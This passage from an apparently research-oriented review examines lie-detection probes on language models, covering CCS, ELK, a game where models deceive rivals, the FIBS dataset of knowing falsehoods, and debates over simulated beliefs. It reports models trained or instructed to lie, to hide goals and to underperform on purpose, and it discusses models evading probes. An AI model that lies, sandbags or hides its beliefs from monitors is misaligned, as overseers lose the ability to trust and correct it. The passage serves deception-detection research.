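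Jayabahu tested this on models that had learned the game through rewards and on models that had merely received instructions to deceive rivals. To make sure that the probe couldn't just detect a particular output letter, the game used a new letter code in every conversation. One set of probes was trained on allies only and the other on both kinds of user. These are some of the AUROCs for truth on rival conversations, from the last layer:

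| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, always gives rivals the same answer | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, always gives rivals the same answer | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first three rows, the probe trained on conversations with allies ranked almost every pair of conversations with rivals in the wrong order. Probes trained on both kinds of user ranked them perfectly, so a linear probe could still read the true value from the activations.

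In the last two rows, the models had learned to give rivals the same answer every time, which was false about half the time. The ally-trained probes did much better here, so identical training labels don't determine whether a probe will be reversed or which feature it will follow.

Reversing the first probe's ranking would fix it for rivals but make it wrong for allies. The mixed training data solves this by including cases where the true and prescribed answers differ. However, the mixed set also had 700 examples instead of roughly 350. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so we can't credit all of the improvement to separating the labels.

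A more serious limit on the perfect scores is that the instructions state the secret value outright, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. On an instructed Gemma model, probes trained on both kinds of user did no better than chance up to layer 16 but scored 1.000 in later layers, which counts against simple copying. But no attempt to train a model by reward to play this version produced reliable deception of rivals.

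Mixed training also requires labelled examples of deception, and someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have any. Jayabahu does not offer a way to identify a truth probe without such examples.

Comparisons between prompts can also depend on whether the probe is retrained for each one. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B various instructions for dealing with rivals and trained a new ally-only probe for each. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained once and applied to 14 sets of instructions, ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000, which suggests that the instructions hadn't reversed how the model represents truth. With one set, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986, although both were perfect on allies. Keeping the probe fixed isn't always better, though. Fixed probes trained on the simple game scored as low as 0.282 on the queue version,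 where retrained ones reached 1.000.

Jayabahu could see the aliasing because the test data included rival features. With the original film reviews, truth and agreement with the review's tone also coincide in the test data, so that data cannot tell them apart.

### Labelling what a model knows to be false

The labels in BoolQ record whether an answer is correct. Someone who wants to detect lying needs to know something else, namely whether the model believes what it says. The two can differ:

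| | Model believes its answer | Model believes its answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Honest and right | Knowing falsehood |
| Wrong answer | Honest mistake | Knowing falsehood |

The BoolQ label separates the rows of this table, and *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) aims to label the columns. It defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes is false, even if the statement is true.

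Nobody can look up a model's beliefs, so the researchers accept any of three kinds of evidence:

- The conversation contains clear evidence. For example, a tool reports that a payment failed and the model tells the user it went through.
- The model gives one answer under neutral conditions and a different one under some pressure or incentive to say otherwise.
- The model's training required it to learn the fact. This covers well-known facts as well as facts that researchers deliberately trained into a model.

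The training dataset FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings) relies mainly on evidence in the conversation and on well-known facts, so researchers can use the same labels for many models. It contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, called families, and exactly half of the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood.

Hollinsworth and colleagues made 76% of the transcripts by adding a follow-up question, such as whether the last answer was accurate, to conversations from existing datasets. The original answer and the final reply can each be honest or deceptive, which gives four combinations. The label depends only on the final reply.

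One family includes 6,482 BoolQ transcripts from the Liars' Bench benchmark, in which models had learned to answer wrongly when the prompt began with a certain type of phrase. In one transcript, the passage says that ruby is red by definition. The user asks whether blue rubies exist, and the assistant answers "False". When the user then asks whether anything in the response might be wrong, the assistant says that the answer was substantially flawed. The transcript counts as a falsehood even though the BoolQ answer is correct.

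This largely removes the shortcut that worked on the original datasets. The BoolQ family has 1,998 transcripts of each combination, so a probe that detected only whether the original answer was honest would be right half the time. Across the whole dataset, the honesty code for the earlier part of the conversation matches the label in 52% of transcripts.

The researchers also balanced the number of messages and the length of the final reply between truthful and false transcripts within each family, to control for some of the other features a probe might use. About 39,000 of the final replies are stock phrases that appear under both labels, so a probe has to use the rest of the conversation to classify them.

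Labels that depend on belief are harder to check than class labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, measured against the verdicts of another language model, Claude Fable 5. It was instructed to judge whether a knowledgeable reader in the assistant's position would consider the reply false. This is a reasonable check on the text, but it doesn't test what any particular model believes.

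The TruthfulQA family treats common misconceptions as statements the model knows to be false. In a test on 40 of the questions, Qwen3.5-122B answered 33 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and gave no clear answer to 2. For the 5 it got wrong, the model might believe the statement labelled a "knowing falsehood".

Some labels also require fine distinctions. In another BoolQ transcript, the passage says that the winner of a golf tournament must return the trophy but may keep a replica. The assistant wrongly answers that the winner keeps the trophy. Asked for evidence, it quotes the passage correctly, mentions the replica and claims that this supports its answer. The dataset labels this reply as truthful, though a reader could reasonably disagree.

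FIBS has other limits that the researchers acknowledge. Most of the conversations are artificial, and a model other than the one being probed wrote almost all of them. Many of the false replies came from models told to lie, and the researchers then removed that instruction from the transcript. A probe trained on this data might learn how a model represents false text it reads, rather than how a model represents a lie it is telling.

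Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on falsehoods that nobody could identify from the transcript. In one test, they kept only the multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way in all ten neutral attempts, then gave the model a hint pointing to a different answer. If the model switched, they counted its new answer as a knowing falsehood. The consistent answers are good evidence of what the model believed before the hint, but a hint that looks like an answer key might change the belief as well as the answer.

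In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. One had been trained to have that goal, so its denial was false and the other's was true. A probe can't separate these cases by their wording, and theirs reached an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with hidden goals, the results ranged from 0.63 to 0.997. The lowest score came from a model trained to do badly at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the goal unless it has just seen an example of its own behaviour, and adding such an example raised the score to 0.93. They may well be right, but if the label depends on whether the model believes it has the goal, and that is uncertain, a low score could mean either a bad probe or a bad label.

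### Harmful statements as false ones

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They tested 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They made contrast pairs by appending "Yes" and "No" to each statement, and counted the probe as correct if it scored the safe statement as true and the harmful one as false.

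They handled negation more carefully than earlier studies did. In a dataset of 1,250 statements, "not" appears in 53% of the harmful ones and 48% of the safe ones, so a probe that detected only this word would be correct about 53% of the time. They also made a control version that replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". For the larger models, this replacement changed the results much more than rephrasing did, which suggests that the probes were using the meaning of "not".

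This control doesn't settle what the labels measure. The safe statements are mostly truer than the harmful ones, but they are also kinder and more socially acceptable, and a model trained to be polite is more likely to agree with them. To separate truth from pleasantness, we would need statements like the last two in this table, which are invented:

| Statement | True? | Pleasant? |
|---|---|---|
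| Women are effective leaders in many fields | Yes | Yes |
| Women are too emotional to lead | No | No |
| Some employers have paid women less for the same work | Yes | No |
| No woman has ever been treated unfairly at work | No | Yes |

Sadiekh and colleagues also propose two measures of whether a probe's scores are coherent. Write s for the scores of the safe statement and h for those of the harmful one, with a subscript for the appended answer. Their contradiction index is:

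$$CI = s_{\text{yes}}\,h_{\text{yes}} + s_{\text{no}}\,h_{\text{no}}$$

Two measures have an ideal value close to zero. The first is high if the probe agrees with both statements or rejects both. The second, polar consistency, compares agreement with one statement to rejection of the other.

A probe that perfectly detected pleasant opinions would give scores of 1 and 0 to the safe statement and 0 and 1 to the harmful one. Its contradiction index would be 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, and its polar consistency would also be 0. Both scores are ideal, so these measures can detect a probe that contradicts itself but not a coherent probe for the wrong feature. In the researchers' simulated examples, a probe that consistently prefers the harmful statement does almost as well on both measures as one that prefers the safe statement.

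The probes reached 75% accuracy in only 28% of the layers of the larger models and 1.6% of the layers of the smaller ones. Where they did well, the results show that CCS can separate harmful statements from safe ones. Showing that the probes measure what the model believes would require a test like those in the last two rows of the table.

### A checklist for test data

No dataset can rule out every possible rival to truth, but each of these checks would catch a failure that researchers have already observed.

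- Include cases where truth and the rival feature give different answers, and report them separately. In Jayabahu's game, a probe could be perfect on allies and almost perfectly wrong on rivals.
- Choose the probe's sign and layer on other data. Random probes reached about 75% on some of the original datasets with the help of the sign choice.
- Make sure that simple features of the text don't predict the label. Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes achieved a very low loss by detecting negation, and SNLI labels can be predicted from only one of the two sentences.
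- Check what the model believes under neutral conditions. Otherwise a common misconception may count as a lie when the model simply believes it, as could happen with some of the TruthfulQA questions in FIBS.
- Confirm that the model really behaves differently in the two contexts. On the capitals dataset, Mallen and colleagues found a floor of 0.89 and a ceiling of 0.93, so their measure of recovery was almost meaningless.
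- Use several kinds of task and several wordings. On Mistral-7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap between Bob's and Alice's answers with a single prompt template and nothing with a mixture of templates.
- Add irrelevant text and see whether the scores change. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, the researchers put unrelated sentences or strings of random characters before a statement. These should not have affected its truth, but they often changed the probes' output.
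- Include questions whose answers are not written in the prompt. The perfect scores in the simple version of Jayabahu's game could come from a stored copy of the secret value.
- When comparing prompts or models, report a fixed probe alongside newly trained ones where possible. The same rival conversations gave AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 depending on which probe Jayabahu used.
- Test on unbalanced data and on questions without a definite answer, because the 2026 stress tests found that methods which worked on ordinary maths problems could fail on both.

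## What do results on these datasets show about eliciting latent knowledge?

Results on these datasets show that an unsupervised probe can find correct answers to ordinary questions in a model's activations. They don't show that it can find what a model believes, and they are weaker evidence still about a model that hides its beliefs. Burns and colleagues presented their work as a proof of concept that finding a model's representation of truth may not require an outside source of right answers. How much of that they proved depends on which of these claims we have in mind:

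| Claim, from weakest to strongest | Evidence it would take | Can sentiment, topic and question-answering data supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The probe recovers the dataset's labels | Higher accuracy than a random probe on new questions, with the sign chosen on other data | Yes |
| One feature serves several tasks | A probe that works on new tasks with the same weights and the same sign | Yes |
| That feature is truth | Accuracy where the true answer isn't the one that fits the text or that people expect | Sentiment and topic data can't; a few BoolQ or PIQA questions might |
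| It is the model's own belief | Agreement with the model where it is honestly mistaken | No |
| The probe would still find the belief if the model concealed it or people couldn't check it | Tests on models that conceal what they know, and on questions nobody can answer yet | No |

### What the labels can settle

CCS did recover labels on film reviews, where it beat random probes by a wide margin, but it did not beat them on AG News. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote ARC's report on ELK, found it unsurprising that CCS could match a model's zero-shot answers, because a model is likely to have a clear internal feature for what it is about to output. Burns was surprised that anyone could find such a feature without labels. Christiano was more interested in how much CCS improves on the zero-shot answers, and he estimated that it closed about half the gap between them and the supervised probe. By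 the published averages, CCS closed 40% of the gap from the uncalibrated answers (62.8% accuracy) and 24% of the gap from the calibrated ones (67.2%).

The original data is also good enough to test whether one feature works for several tasks. Burns and his co-authors may have chosen the probe's sign again for each dataset, which would weaken their transfer result, but the shared probe in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* still makes it fairly plausible that one feature does.

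Calling that feature truth is a problem because, on film reviews, truth and agreement with the review's tone are the same by construction. BoolQ and PIQA could contain some questions with surprising answers, but someone would have to pick them out and report accuracy on them separately.

In December 2022, an early critic of the paper described another feature that a probe could find instead of truth. Suppose one activation is +1 when a text ends in "yes" and −1 when it ends in "no", but has the wrong sign in 1% of texts. The average for the "yes" texts is then 0.98. Centring subtracts this average, which leaves 99% of the "yes" texts at +0.02 and the rest at −1.98. The "no" texts have the same values with the signs reversed. A probe with a large enough weight on this activation would score nearly every "yes" text close to 1 and nearly every "no" text close to 0. Its CCS loss would be about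 0.03, and it would answer "yes" to almost every question.

Burns replied that, in practice, CCS seemed to work instead of finding odd features like this one. The critic accepted this, perhaps too quickly. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes later did something similar with negation, although they used a small neural network instead of a linear probe.

### Belief is a different target

The same critic pointed out that the 2022 experiments measured agreement with the right answers, not latent knowledge. Suppose a model believes the right answer to 90 of 100 questions and the wrong answer to the other ten. A perfect probe for its beliefs would score 90%, while a probe for what most people would say might score 98%. The usual scoring would rank the second probe higher, although we want the first.

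To test whether a probe detects belief, researchers need independent evidence that the model holds some false belief, and then they need to check that the probe reports it. FIBS collects similar evidence by comparing a model's answers under neutral conditions with its answers under pressure.

A standard way to tell what a person believes is to look at how they bet and act. In an interview with Vikrant Varma, one of the researchers behind the "Banana" and "Shed" experiments, AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan observed that this test fails for a model that may be deceiving us (Filan, 2024). If people decide how much freedom to give the model based on what it seems to believe, it has a reason to bet as if it held the beliefs they would like it to have.

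The models in these tests may not have had beliefs of their own. Burns guessed that the only truth-like features in language models of the time corresponded very roughly to what a human would say is true. If he was right, CCS succeeded on film reviews by finding a feature of that kind, and its success can't show which feature it would find in a model that also represented its own beliefs.

In an online discussion of the "Banana" and "Shed" results in December 2023, one commenter argued that a model trained only to predict human text contains nothing but simulations of the people who write it. In his view, the closest thing to the model's own knowledge would be a kind of weighted average of human opinion.

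Another commenter disagreed and gave the example of a story in which a mother bakes cookies and her children go to the kitchen expecting to eat some, but the father has already finished them. To predict that the children will find no cookies, a model has to track what is true in the story as well as what the characters believe. The commenter thought it would be simpler for a model to keep one account of reality and store everything else as small departures from it than to build a new account for each speaker. This is a good reason to expect something like truth inside a text predictor, but it is an argument about what would be useful to a model, and neither commenter had tested it.

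### How far film reviews are from ELK

Christiano and colleagues posed the problem of eliciting knowledge that a system has and people lack. But every question in the ten datasets has a label because some person could answer it or, for film reviews, because the reviewer gave a star rating.

This affects the scoring as well as the difficulty. If the answer key for 400 test questions contains four errors that most people would make, a perfect truth probe scores 99%, while a perfect probe for what a human would say scores 100%. The two probes give the same answers on the other 396 questions. With more data of the same kind, the human-answer probe would still score slightly higher, even though it is worse at identifying what is true.

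The models also had no reason to hide whether a review was favourable. The nearest thing to a test of this was the prefix of absurd answers, which seriously affected only one of the six models. The December 2022 critic said that either CCS avoids a rare failure or the test was too weak to tell. He also noted that 71% accuracy means a 29% error rate, which is high when the question is whether an AI system will kill everyone. A probe that works on factual questions might also do worse on questions about a model's own plans.

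Burns had listed most of these gaps himself. When he explained how the paper fits into a larger plan for AI safety, he wrote that it doesn't show that anyone can recover superhuman knowledge, detect active deception, or separate what a model believes from what a human would say. For his longer-term proposal, he also assumed that the model doesn't try to obscure its activations.

Burns was optimistic because CCS, which needs no labels, treats easy and hard questions alike, so success on the easy ones should be some evidence about the hard ones. This argument is reasonable about the method but weaker about the model, because a superhuman model may contain features that current models lack. Burns acknowledged that this difference could be important.

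One reader suggested narrowing the gap with scientific questions that are open now but likely to be settled soon. Researchers would record the probe's answers now and score them once the questions were settled. They would learn the most from questions where the experts' best guess turned out to be wrong, since a probe that had learned to track human opinion would get those wrong too. This would test the probe on questions people can't check yet, but not on a model that is hiding something.

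Another reader worried that if developers reward a model for passing the probe during training, they may teach the model to pass without being honest. Burns agreed that his proposal wasn't robust enough for that use, but he thought it would still be very useful to get honest answers from a superhuman model that nobody had trained against the probe.

### Burns's case for a few truth-like features

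Burns didn't expect CCS, as published, to find the beliefs of a superhuman language model. Such a model would probably still represent what a human would say, and CCS might find that instead. He thought this was solvable, provided that four things hold:

1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find all of them, for example by searching for one, then for another that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
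3. One of them is whether the statement is actually true.
4. Some further property, which doesn't require labels, picks that one out.

He expected few features because a model has limited use for them. Working out whether a claim is true and whether people think it is true helps the model, but working out whether Bill Gates in particular would think so rarely does, unless the prompt calls for it.

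He expected one of them to be truth because a good predictor, given a run of very hard questions all answered correctly, should predict that the next answer will be correct too. Representing correctness therefore helps it even where no human knows the answer.

Choosing among N candidate features takes log₂N bits, so two candidates need one bit and eight need three. Burns usually imagined one to three bits, and didn't think even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would be very different.

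His main example of the last step has two candidate features, one for what the model believes and one for what a human would say. Researchers would ask the model questions that no human can answer. The feature for what a human would say should give probabilities near 0.5, while the belief feature should give probabilities near 0 or 1.

A reader objected that people are often confident and wrong, as they would be when watching the doctored footage of the diamond. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people have no real opinion, use them to identify the right feature, and then apply that feature to the footage too. The reader accepted that this might work, but worried that a deceptive model might not represent the truth at all while it is in use.

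Burns also sketched a harder case, in which the second candidate is what a misaligned AI would say. The two candidates disagree exactly when the misaligned AI would lie. If lying requires keeping track of the lies, researchers should be able to predict the disagreements better from the misaligned AI's representations than from the honest AI's.

This research plan is more careful than its critics sometimes acknowledge, but results on the original datasets don't test any of the four conditions. Truth and human opinion almost never differ in those datasets, and the twenty perpendicular probes may all have detected the same feature.

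### Many simulated believers

The most common objection is that a model may represent far more than a few sets of beliefs. The December 2022 critic expected hundreds, because language models are good at role-play. A superhuman model could simulate a brilliant anarchist, liberal and monarchist, who would disagree in overlapping ways, and the majority might be wrong. These characters would also be confident about questions no human can answer, so asking such questions wouldn't rule them out. The critic allowed that the model's own knowledge might have the strongest signal and wanted experiments to test this.

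Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist in future unsupervised methods. In the online discussion, they added a case that is especially hard to exclude. A capable agent often reasons by imagining a world in which it is wrong about something, so it might represent a near copy of itself that is mistaken on exactly the point a researcher is asking about. The copy's beliefs would be as consistent as the agent's own and would match the known answers everywhere else.

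Varma gave Filan a more everyday version, in which a false statement that Republicans would endorse appears in text that a Republican seems to have written. The model might plausibly represent both the fact and the Republican's view. Both satisfy negation consistency, and it is unclear which would be more salient. Varma said that the more powerful models get, the more he doubts that any consistency check will separate true beliefs from simulated ones.

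A reply to Burns's post put the objection in mathematical terms. In its example, each fact has its own activation, which is 1 for a statement of that fact, −1 for its negation, and 0 for statements about other facts. With three facts, the weights (1, 1, 1) classify every statement correctly. The weights (1, 1, −1) get the third fact backwards, but still give every statement and its negation opposite scores. If each weight is either 1 or −1, there are 8 such sets of weights for three facts, and 2ⁿ for n facts.

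The commenter didn't think real models store facts one by one. Models might instead store them in groups, such as the claims on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. Ten groups that a probe can flip independently would give Burns's 1,024 candidates, and thirty would give over a billion.

Someone answered that a model can't have exponentially many features, because the number of its parameters limits how much it can compute. They were counting features the model actually computes, whereas the original claim was about directions that would get a low loss. The number of low-loss directions matters more for CCS, since the loss doesn't depend on whether the model uses a direction. A better method might look only for features the model uses, but nobody in the exchange knew how to define such features.

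The first commenter also suggested avoiding the choice by treating a plan as dangerous if any salient, consistent feature separates it from plans that are obviously fine. If the model's belief is one of those features, this catches every plan the model correctly represents as bad, but it also raises false alarms. The method would still need a way to exclude arbitrary features, or it would flag every plan.

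There is less direct evidence for the objection than its popularity suggests. The DeepMind team tried to get CCS to find other people's beliefs, using statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. They mostly got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. Most of the team still put the chance that their hypothesis was right at 90–95%, and one member put it at 75%. The experiments with Alice aren't conclusive either, as Varma conceded to Filan.

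He saw some hope of telling a model's own beliefs from other people's by how the model computes them, rather than by whether they are consistent. A model might work out what is true in its earlier layers and what some character thinks in later ones. Or it might represent its own beliefs linearly and other people's in a more complicated way, so that a linear probe would find its own. He knew of no established difference of this kind. The study of stories mentioned earlier is some evidence against the second idea, since linear probes could read both the facts and the protagonist's belief from the same model.

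Christiano was less worried about rival features. He thought that if truth has a very simple representation, stricter consistency checks should easily exclude answers that are merely calculated to look true. He worried more that a model might have no simple representation of truths beyond human understanding. Varma explained to Filan that this could happen because training encourages a model to keep a concept easy to read out if it affects the next word, but not if people never write about it. Burns gave a 75–80% probability that a superhuman model would represent truth in the way he needed, possibly after an easy modification such as a suitable prompt. Christiano thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth would be simpler than the alternatives, at least until models were some way past human level.

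### What labels add

Supervised probes deserve more credit than they usually get in this debate. Every labelled example that a rival feature gets wrong is evidence against that feature. Logistic regression is therefore unlikely to follow "Banana" or Alice's random opinions, which match the labels only half the time.

Christiano argued that supervised and unsupervised probes depend on much the same assumption, that truth has a simple representation. If it does, answering honestly is simpler than almost any way of cheating, and a supervised probe that favours simple solutions should also find that representation. He would use whatever labels were available, but if a probe did well only with them, he would suspect that it had overfitted. Burns largely agreed that unsupervised methods are mainly valuable for validation, which is a more modest role than the paper's title suggests.

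However, because humans supplied the labels, they can't rule out that a probe is tracking what a human would say. People also can't label the cases ELK is about, so a supervised probe has to generalize from questions people can answer to questions they can't. On the quirky models, supervised probes did this better than CCS. Those models had at least learned the right answers to the hard questions, which researchers could confirm.

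Varma favoured combining consistency checks with labels wherever the truth is known. Each time the probe failed, researchers would collect better labels for that kind of case, so the probe would never have to generalise very far. He expected this to work quite well up to a point. Canavan and colleagues later tried a version that used labels only from an easy task, and it only partly solved their problems.

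### Where the researchers went next

In a poll at the end of 2023, the DeepMind team gave a more than 95% chance that CCS would not be directly helpful for alignment, and a 70% chance that the same was true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. They accepted that supervision is probably feasible in many cases less severe than the worst case.

A 2025 method by Wen and colleagues, including Burns, also relies on consistency but doesn't use a probe. It searches for true-or-false labels that don't contradict one another and for which the model can predict each one from the others. The researchers used it to train a chat assistant from the base version of Anthropic's Haiku 3.5, and this assistant outperformed a similar one trained with human supervision.

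The 2025 method is an advance in training without labels, but it moves away from one of Burns's earlier requirements. In 2022 he avoided using model outputs because they mostly predict what humans would say. The new method depends on the model's output probabilities, and its tests use tasks that people can label. We can't tell from his co-authorship whether he still expects a model to have only a few truth-like features.

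Fabien Roger, whose post introduced random probes as a baseline, also co-wrote the 2026 stress tests. He and his co-authors haven't given up on unsupervised elicitation, and they call for future work on it to prioritize addressing the failures they found.
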